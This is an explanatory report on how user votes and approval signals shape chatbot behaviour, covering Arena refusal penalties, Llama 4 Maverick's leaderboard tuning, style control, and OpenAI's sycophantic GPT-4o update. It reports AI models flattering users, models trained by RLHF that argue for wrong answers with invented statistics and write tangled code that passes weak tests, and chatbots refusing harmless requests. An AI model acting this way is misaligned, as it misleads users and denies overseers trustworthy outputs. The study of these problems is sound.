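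Reversing votes of this kind also changed the ranking of chatbots. Sixteen of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 rating points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A chatbot's place can therefore depend heavily on whether the people running the comparison accept users' views on refusals, though this doesn't mean the new ranking is the correct one.

Both readings could be right for different prompts. A judge seems biased if it forgives a chatbot for refusing to explain how to cheat in a video game, but sensible if the refused request was for help with a scam. Comparing the judges' leniency on harmful and harmless prompts would test this, but Pasch doesn't report their verdicts separately for the two. People would probably have to label the prompts, because the moderation tool misses a good deal of toxic content. Developers can correct a judge's scores with a small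 sample of human ratings, but they must first decide whose ratings to use, because Arena users and paid workers would shift the scores in different directions.

A refusal also protects other people less if the user can get the answer elsewhere. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied this with a discrete choice model, which infers from people's choices how much they value each feature of their options. They fitted it to Arena data to estimate how much users want to make risky requests and which chatbots they prefer when some may refuse.

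Proprietary chatbots gave better answers than open-source ones but refused more requests. In the model, this strictness helps weaker open-source chatbots compete by attracting people with risky requests to them. Requiring every chatbot to follow the same moderation rules could shift more of the market to the proprietary ones. These predictions are about market share, whereas Arena's visitors neither pay nor choose which two chatbots reply. But if people with harmful requests switch to another chatbot, one company's refusals protect the public less than its violation rate suggests.

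The link between quality and strictness may also explain a difference between Pasch's two papers. In the paper on users, the penalty for ethical refusals is 37 percentage points, not 32, after adjusting for which chatbot wrote each answer. If better chatbots refuse more often, their quality would hide part of the penalty unless the analysis adjusts for it.

### Answers that leave out the details

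A chatbot can also give general information and leave out anything dangerous. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react to this and to several kinds of refusal. In the study, 480 people in the United States each rated eight replies, giving 3,840 ratings.

Participants imagined having a particular motive for each question. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book, or looking for material to offend certain groups. Half of the motives were innocent and half malicious. GPT-4o had written five replies to every question in advance:

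- a direct refusal, such as "I can't answer that"
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that redirects the user to a safer topic
- partial compliance, a deliberately vague reply that never says it is holding anything back
- full compliance, a complete and specific answer

People rated the replies on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration. Full compliance was rated best, even when the imagined motive was malicious, and direct refusals were rated worst. Partial compliance lowered positive ratings by less than half as much as a direct refusal did, and refusals with a reason or a redirection fell in between. The motive made almost no difference to the ratings, which depended most on whether the reply matched what the participant had expected.

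The researchers then scored the same kinds of reply with five reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. Of the four alternatives to a full answer, people had liked partial compliance best, but the models often ranked it last. When the user's motive was malicious, several models gave their highest scores to direct refusals.

The six reward models also disagreed with each other. On a separate set of questions that looked harmful, two ranked full compliance first whatever the user's motive, while the others ranked it lower. A developer who switches from one reward model to another could therefore reverse the pressure on a chatbot to refuse. Zheng and colleagues also found that nine chatbots seldom complied partially, and they think this is partly because of how reward models score partial compliance.

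People may have liked partial compliance because they didn't notice what was missing. The participants were playing a role and didn't need the information, so a vague reply caused them no trouble. A real user with a legitimate question might be more annoyed to discover later that the chatbot had withheld the useful part than to be refused honestly. The replies were also single messages, so participants couldn't ask for more.

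Partial compliance also complicates safety tests. Under *XSTEST*'s broad definition of compliance, a vague reply to a harmful prompt could count as a violation even if it contained nothing dangerous.

### How refusals have changed

The chatbots in Pasch's data often refused in a different style from current ones. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, most of them recent. The models did not comply in 77% of cases. GPT-5.5 sorted these replies by the reason they gave, and its labels closely matched those of human annotators on a sample (a kappa of 0.86).

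| Reason for refusing | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% |
| No reason given | 23% |
| The chatbot's rules or policies forbid it | 6% |
| The chatbot is unable to do it | 1% |

Older models were more likely to give no reason for refusing. GPT-4o gave none in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 appealed to ethics in 92%. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Many refusals now offer some help, with 39% including useful information or guidance on a safer alternative.

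Pasch's category of ethical refusals includes several of these types. One example in the paper on users is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", which Li and colleagues would classify as giving no reason. The large penalty in Arena may therefore be partly a reaction to curt refusals rather than to moral objections.

Current refusals could be more or less popular than those in Pasch's data. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, people liked refusals with a reason somewhat better than direct ones, which suggests that the newer style should do better. But Li and colleagues found that refusals now often criticise the request, including in about 40% of cases involving suicide or self-harm, where criticism may add to a user's distress. They analysed only what the models wrote, so it is unclear how users would vote on these refusals.

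## Llama 4 Maverick and answers that win votes by style

Arena's users tend to vote against refusals and for answers that are long, neatly formatted and cheerful. In April 2025, Meta reached second place on the site with a version of Llama 4 Maverick it had tuned for conversation. The version it released for download came 32nd.

### Two versions of one model

Meta released Maverick on the first weekend of April and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, as Arena was then called. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher. The rating belonged to a different model from the one people could download. Meta disclosed in the fine print that it had used an "experimental chat version" that it had "optimized for conversationality", as The Verge reported in *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

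On 8 April, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes. Its statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was a customised model, and that LMArena was updating its policies to prevent such confusion. LMArena also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April, as The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Score differences on the leaderboard were often small, so a gap of 30 places may overstate the difference in popularity.

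Meta replied that it experiments "with all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat version that "also performs well on LMArena". According to The Verge, the site's rules did not explicitly forbid what Meta had done. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported.

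### The published comparisons and the benchmark scores

The experimental version consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* calls it baffling that users kept preferring answers that were "often incorrect and overly verbose". This is one journalist's impression from reading the comparisons, without a count, so it isn't clear how often a wrong answer beat a right one.

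The downloadable version did better on benchmarks than its 32nd place might suggest. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points on an index of seven tests, compared with 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for DeepSeek's V3. The firm later raised Maverick's score to 50, after deciding to accept answers phrased as "The best answer is A". *Llama 4 Maverick*, a profile by the research group Epoch AI, ranks the model 15th of the 101 the group was tracking at the time. Maverick was much weaker on long texts. In a reading test by the fiction site Fiction.live, it scored 28.1% on stories of 120,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%.

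Epoch AI and LMArena track different models, so the ranks of 15th and 32nd aren't strictly comparable. The benchmark scores are all for the downloadable version, so they can't show whether tuning Maverick for conversation made the experimental version more or less accurate.

### How style control works

Arena already had a way to estimate how much of a rating comes from style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced it in August 2024 and explain it in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Normally, Arena predicts each vote only from the difference between two chatbots' ratings. Style control adds four features of the answers: their length and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. With length alone, the formula becomes

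$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A - g\,d)/400}}, \qquad d = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

Here $\ell$ is an answer's length in tokens, and $g$ is the value of extra length in rating points. The software estimates $g$ and the ratings together from the votes. Dividing by the total length makes 20 extra tokens matter more between short answers (20 and 40 tokens give $d = 0.33$) than between long ones (500 and 520 give $d = 0.02$).

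Suppose voters compare answers from two chatbots, Chatty and Terse, 1,000 times. Chatty's answers are usually three times as long as Terse's, but on some questions they are the same length.

| Answers | Votes | Chatty wins | Chatty's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatty's is three times as long ($d = 0.5$) | 800 | 480 (60%) | 70 |
| Equally long ($d = 0$) | 200 | 90 (45%) | −35 |
| All | 1,000 | 570 (57%) | 49 |

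Without style control, Chatty ranks first by 49 points. With style control, the ratings must match the votes on equally long answers, so Terse ranks first by 35. The software attributes the remaining 105 points to length, which makes $g$ about 210.

On the real leaderboard, style control moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

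Style control can remove too much. Chatty may write more on maths problems because it shows its working, and users may vote for its answers because the working helps them. Style control would still attribute those votes to length. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem and suggest randomised trials as a remedy. Such a trial could show users a long and a short version of the same answer.

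Style control can also correct too little, because it adjusts only for the features it measures. The experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth under style control, still far above the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. Either the experimental version gave better answers or voters liked something about it other than length and formatting.

Tone may also have helped Maverick win votes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) added the number of emoji and each chatbot's tone to the ranking formula. A Gemini model labelled the tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. After the change, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose. Here too, cheerful answers may have been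 better in other ways.

No version of style control checks whether an answer is true. If two answers have the same length, layout and tone, and users prefer the false one, the rating of the chatbot that wrote it still rises.

### Length and waiting time on another leaderboard

The preference for length also appears outside Arena. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a leaderboard that collects votes inside a chat application, where the company occasionally asks users to compare their current chatbot's next answer with another chatbot's. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are raw figures for very large differences in length, and some of the effect may come from better chatbots writing more.

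Users also preferred formatted answers and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. The table shows how some chatbots' ranks changed when the company adjusted for length, for formatting, or for length, formatting and loading time together. Chatbots can share a rank.

| Chatbot | No adjustment | Length | Formatting | All three |
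|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length adjustment. OpenAI's o3 often answered in plain text, and it gained four places when Scale AI adjusted for formatting alone. It stayed at its original rank when Scale AI adjusted for everything, so a chatbot's corrected rank depends a good deal on which features the leaderboard's owner adjusts for.

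The publicly available Maverick was near the bottom with or without the adjustment, but after adjustment it was only 113 points behind the leader, GPT-5 Chat. With a gap that size, GPT-5 Chat would win about 66% of comparisons between the two.

### Choosing the best of 27

Meta also had many chances to find a version that voters liked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) identified 27 private Meta models on Arena leading up to the Llama 4 release. Companies could test such models anonymously and publish only the score they wanted.

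Picking the highest of several scores inflates a rating even if all the models are equally good, because some will score high by luck. On average, the best of two identical models scores 0.56 standard errors above its true rating, the best of ten 1.5, and the best of 27 about 2.0. To demonstrate this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a standard error of about 11 points. At that level of error, the best of 27 identical copies would gain roughly 20 points, which corresponds to winning 53% of votes instead of 50%.

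Arena responded that the two copies' uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who picks the highest-scoring of several versions benefits from that noise. More usefully, Arena estimated the gain from such selection at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks as new votes come in after release. Singh and colleagues' simulations are a poor guide to its size. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and both figures depend on how much they assumed the versions would differ.

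Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for. For companies that have tested more than ten versions at once, it promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh votes. Neither side is neutral, since Arena runs the leaderboard and many of Singh's colleagues work at Cohere, which competes on it.

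Luck probably matters less than real differences between versions. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Aya model, one scored 1097 and the other 1059. Arena considers it good that testing helps companies find their best model. But the best model on Arena is the one voters like most, so private testing will also help a company find the version with the most appealing style.

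### Copying ChatGPT's manner

Researchers had seen style mislead raters well before Maverick. In 2023, several groups cheaply trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained similar imitations and compared them with ChatGPT on 255 prompts. About 70 crowd workers, who didn't know which model wrote each answer, judged around 70% of the best imitation's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

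Benchmarks gave a different result. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, for two sizes of Meta's LLaMA model.

| Model | Before training | After training on varied ChatGPT answers | After training on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Broad imitation made the models worse at factual questions and didn't improve them at programming or on MMLU. The models did learn ChatGPT's style. Before training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and after training it did so in 81%. The share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, an imitation model gave a confident, tidy and completely wrong answer about two machine-learning methods.

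The crowd workers may have been right in some cases, because they rated everyday requests, and a model can write a good birthday message while knowing less trivia. Before imitation training, the models also often failed to follow instructions at all, so part of the improvement was real. But a developer who relied on these ratings would have concluded that the imitation models nearly matched ChatGPT and missed the loss of factual accuracy. Using GPT-4 as the judge wouldn't have helped, because its ratings showed the same trends.

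### Training on approval

Gudibande and colleagues' models copied a persuasive style from ChatGPT. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that models can also develop such a style when trained to win people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically adjust a chatbot to score highly with a reward model trained on people's choices.

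In one experiment, a small Llama 2 model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the other experiment, a small DeepSeek model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could compare approval with correctness before and after RLHF.

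The researchers used two reward models for the passages. One was trained on judgments of similar arguments by people with no time limit, and the other on Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded any program that passed two very simple tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people check programs in much the same way.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
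|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, untimed judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training, the question-answering model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that still passed the checks people thought of. The students put in slightly more effort than before, spending 558 seconds on each program, up from 540, and writing slightly more tests.

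However, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which few people can read in the three minutes allowed, so the readers had to depend heavily on the model's argument. With an hour each, they would presumably have accepted fewer wrong answers. The models were also small, and a stronger one might more easily win approval by being right. Training on more careful judgements wasn't enough to prevent the problem, since the share of wrong answers accepted for the passages rose by about 24 points with either reward model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

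Later work also found that votes and accuracy can diverge, though it offers less direct evidence that people are being misled. Singh and colleagues trained a small Cohere model on different amounts of Arena data and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B. When Arena data made up 70% of the training set, it won 49.9%, while its MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that an LLM judge, not human voters, had decided these comparisons. The model may also have improved at open-ended requests, which MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, wouldn't detect. Arena later found a weak correlation between real users' votes and factual accuracy.

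### When style is what users want

Style is often part of a good answer. A numbered list makes instructions easier to follow, and someone chatting for fun may reasonably prefer a warm reply to a dry one. Tone can also be what the user asked for. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time on Arena, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to users who had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun. On this view, a ranking with style control leaves out something people value, and Meta was right to give voters a chattier model but wrong to advertise that model's rating alongside a different model. Arena's developers don't treat style as an error, and they introduced style control so that people could see the effect of style separately.

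The argument is weaker when style changes what people believe. Wen and colleagues paid readers $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Readers earned less when a persuasive argument misled them, so their mistakes weren't expressions of a taste for persuasive arguments. An Arena user who votes for the more confident of two answers may enjoy the confident style, or may wrongly take it as a sign of accuracy. The vote is the same in both cases, so someone has to check the facts to tell them apart.

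## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers also measure approval among their own users, and in April 2025 OpenAI based a release decision on it. The company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The update had done well in automated tests and a trial with users, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the release.

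### OpenAI's checks before a release

Much of what outsiders know about the decision comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, engineers tested many small training changes separately, combined them in a single model and ran four kinds of checks on it.

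| Check | What it covered | Power over a launch | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Evidence of usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model came across to experienced staff who talked with it | Advice | "Slightly off", according to some testers |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Could block | Good enough to proceed |
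| A/B test | Thumbs, choices between two answers, and usage, from a small number of users | Evidence of usefulness | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used the results mostly to track progress, not to block a launch. It tested answers about suicide and health as well, but doesn't say whether poor results on those tests could block a launch.

No check measured sycophancy, even though the company's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Tests built around malicious users were unlikely to catch flattery. Someone who asks for an opinion on a hopeless business plan means no harm, and a reply that praises the plan would pass a two-sided safety test because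 it neither breaks a safety rule nor refuses a harmless request.

### Staff testers against users

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those with users. Users preferred the answers of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

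Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal test. The difference matters because a complaint about tone is much easier to overrule than a warning about behaviour that the company's own rules discourage.

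OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thinks the biggest mistake of the episode was giving automated tests and A/B results more weight than the testers' judgment.

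### From rollout to rollback

The whole episode took less than a week.

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the rollout.
- **Friday 25 April:** The rollout finished. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
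- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users had complained at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. According to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised.

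These complaints don't prove that the A/B test was wrong about what most users liked. They came from the most vocal users, and OpenAI has not published how HH's thumbs ratings changed after launch. A single flattering reply may please the person who receives it, and the pattern becomes obvious only when people compare replies. HH may still have been ahead on average approval when OpenAI withdrew it.

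The version that OpenAI restored, a March update called GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI described GG's answers as "more balanced", but Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding by restoring an even earlier version.

This points to a weakness in A/B tests of any size, which compare a new version only with the current one. If each update is a little more flattering than the last and users like each step, every update can pass while the total change becomes large. A fixed sycophancy test with a maximum allowed score would reveal the drift.

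### The same feedback in training and testing

OpenAI trained its updates partly by reinforcement learning, using reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

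An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this in combination. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.4 higher. If the signals have weights $w_p$ and $w_t$, the flattering answer's advantage in total reward is

$$R_{\text{flattering}} - R_{\text{honest}} = 0.4\,w_t - 0.2\,w_p$$

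| Change | $w_p$ | $w_t$ | Flattering answer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Thumbs signal added | 1 | 0.4 | −0.04 |
| Primary signal weakened | 0.7 | 0 | −0.14 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.4 | +0.02 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one only when both changes are made, so an engineer who tested each change separately would see no problem. The advantage is small, but reinforcement learning applies it repeatedly, which can change the model's behaviour in every kind of conversation.

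OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published an experiment that retrains the model without the thumbs signal. But the explanation fits OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also fits an internal finding, reported by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that engineers had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

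The A/B test could not correct the mistake because it relied on the same kind of feedback as the training. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably earn more of them in a trial, whether it has become more useful or only more flattering. User approval served as a reward in training and influenced both the choice of HH from a handful of candidates and the decision to launch it. Experiments had already shown that training on approval can raise approval without improving accuracy. Of the four checks, only the expert testing relied on people looking for behaviour that nobody had thought to measure.

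Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are still useful. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more suspicious of the thumbs-up, because it isn't clear who regularly presses it or why. He also quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A paid rater who reads praise for someone else's business plan has less reason to enjoy it.

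User feedback had shaped GPT-4o well before April. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this method improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. They were so popular with users that engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. The method may be why GG was sycophantic too.

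### How much a vague doubt should count

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to block launches because of qualitative evidence "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and publish known limitations with each update.

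Lambert, who trains language models, finds OpenAI's decision understandable, partly because testers often have doubts about good models. Models that feel odd are common, he writes, and testers can easily talk themselves into believing that one is good or bad. Many programmers thought Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was worse than its predecessor, but its problems were minor compared with HH's. He estimates that OpenAI also had hundreds of measurements, and nearly all of them looked fine.

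A strict rule of blocking every update that testers have doubts about could stop many good releases. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious flaw, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed updates and 30% of the sound ones. The rule would then block 8 flawed updates and 27 sound ones, or more than three good releases for every bad one. The real figures are unknown, because OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers had doubts about earlier updates that turned out well.

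But a company that doubts an update can delay the launch for a few days and write a test for the suspected problem, instead of blocking the release permanently. If that test caught 90% of the flawed updates and cleared 90% of the sound ones, the company would stop about 7 of the 8 flawed updates and only about 3 of the 27 sound ones. The rest would launch late by however long the test took.

According to the Times, the testers' complaint in April 2025 was specific enough to check. OpenAI could, for instance, have given both versions a set of bad plans and counted how often each praised them. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, and OpenAI had already begun work on its own. The objection is stronger when testers can't say what bothers them. Even then, a company can release the update to a few volunteers first and read their conversations instead of counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down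 ratings.

Releasing a bad update can also do more harm than delaying a good one. A week's delay mildly inconveniences users, while a bad update could reach the about 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't all be due to HH, which was available for only a few days, and reporters' cases don't show how often such crises occur or whether the chatbot caused them. But they do show why average approval is a poor guide to this kind of harm. If a flattering model slightly pleases millions of people and seriously harms a few, its average rating goes up.

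### GPT-5 and the users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the report on safety tests published with the model, compares the two. On prompts likely to provoke flattery, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, where lower is better. GPT-5's fast version scored 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

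Many users found the new model cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. The backlash was so strong that OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

Surge AI, which sells human ratings and training data to AI developers, tested whether the complaints reflected a wider preference. It had 490 paid evaluators compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 850 conversations without knowing which model was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the rest ties. They flagged GPT-4o for sycophancy 9% of the time and GPT-5 for it 2% of the time.

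The margin is small enough to be chance, although Surge AI calls the result a clear preference for GPT-4o. Excluding ties, GPT-4o won about 53% of roughly 770 comparisons, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The topics also suited GPT-4o, since Surge AI asked for subjects such as venting and sensitive life advice and left out science and advanced reasoning.

Still, GPT-5's much lower sycophancy brought no visible gain in preference. The evaluators' comments suggest one reason, as they disagreed about GPT-4o's manner. Some disliked its flattery, including one who had described a lack of success in dating and got reassurance but no constructive advice. Others valued the same warmth and said GPT-4o had sensed how vulnerable they felt. A sycophancy score doesn't measure warmth, so it can't show whether a model lost some of it along with the flattery. A preference vote reflects both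 warmth and flattery but doesn't show how much each contributed.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, while the Journal reported that it could be hundreds of thousands. The percentage understates demand, because only people who paid at least $20 a month could use the model, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat.

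More than 20,000 people signed petitions over GPT-4o's retirement, and one man credited the model with talking him out of suicide. A California judge had combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. Altman had said in October that "some users really love" GPT-4o and that it was harming others. People briefed on the retirement told the Journal that OpenAI had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm.

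### Tests and incentives since GPT-5

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. This repeats the earlier difficulty in a milder form, since a measure of sycophancy helped both to train the model and to judge it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, fears that such training teaches a model to flatter in ways people don't notice, although he considers subtler flattery a large improvement in the short term. The fall in sycophancy in conversations with real users is some evidence against this, because those conversations weren't a fixed test. But if the grader detects only obvious flattery, it would miss subtle flattery there too.

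OpenAI has moved both away from approval data and back toward it. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was trying to measure long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It would still track whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, and HH had done well on measures including daily return. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", including one-click feedback, as Schechner and colleagues reported. He thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of relying on these signals.

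OpenAI has broadened its safety tests. By November 2025, its standard pre-launch checks included signs of delusion or mania and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional dependence, and OpenAI launched it while continuing to investigate. The safety results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) include no separate score for sycophancy. They do include tests for emotional dependence in long conversations with simulated users, which cover part of the same problem but could miss a model that praises a bad business plan without making anyone dependent on it.

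Tests conflicted again in August 2026, when OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies followed OpenAI's rules, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the previous model. Trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies, and OpenAI launched the model.

This decision is easier to defend than the one in April 2025. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the test exaggerates how often such replies occur in practice. The trial with real users counted bad replies instead of approval. But bad replies are rare, and OpenAI had warned in November that small trials measure them very imprecisely. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains such a reply and each model handles 20,000 conversations in the trial. The old model would produce about two bad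 replies. A new model twice as bad would produce about four, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI said it would keep measuring after launch, with far more conversations to count, but by then any additional bad replies would already have reached users.

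## Medical chatbots that pass tests and fail with patients

A trial with users can show whether a chatbot helps people make the right decision, as well as measure approval and bad replies. In a trial published in February 2026, three chatbots working alone named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. A control group without the chatbots did better than the chatbot users.

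### Three chatbots and 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes the trial, which Bean, Payne and colleagues ran from the University of Oxford. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, from hay fever to bleeding around the brain. Each scenario gave the patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, including some irrelevant details. The doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right course of action from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions each patient might have. Any condition on at least one list counted as relevant.

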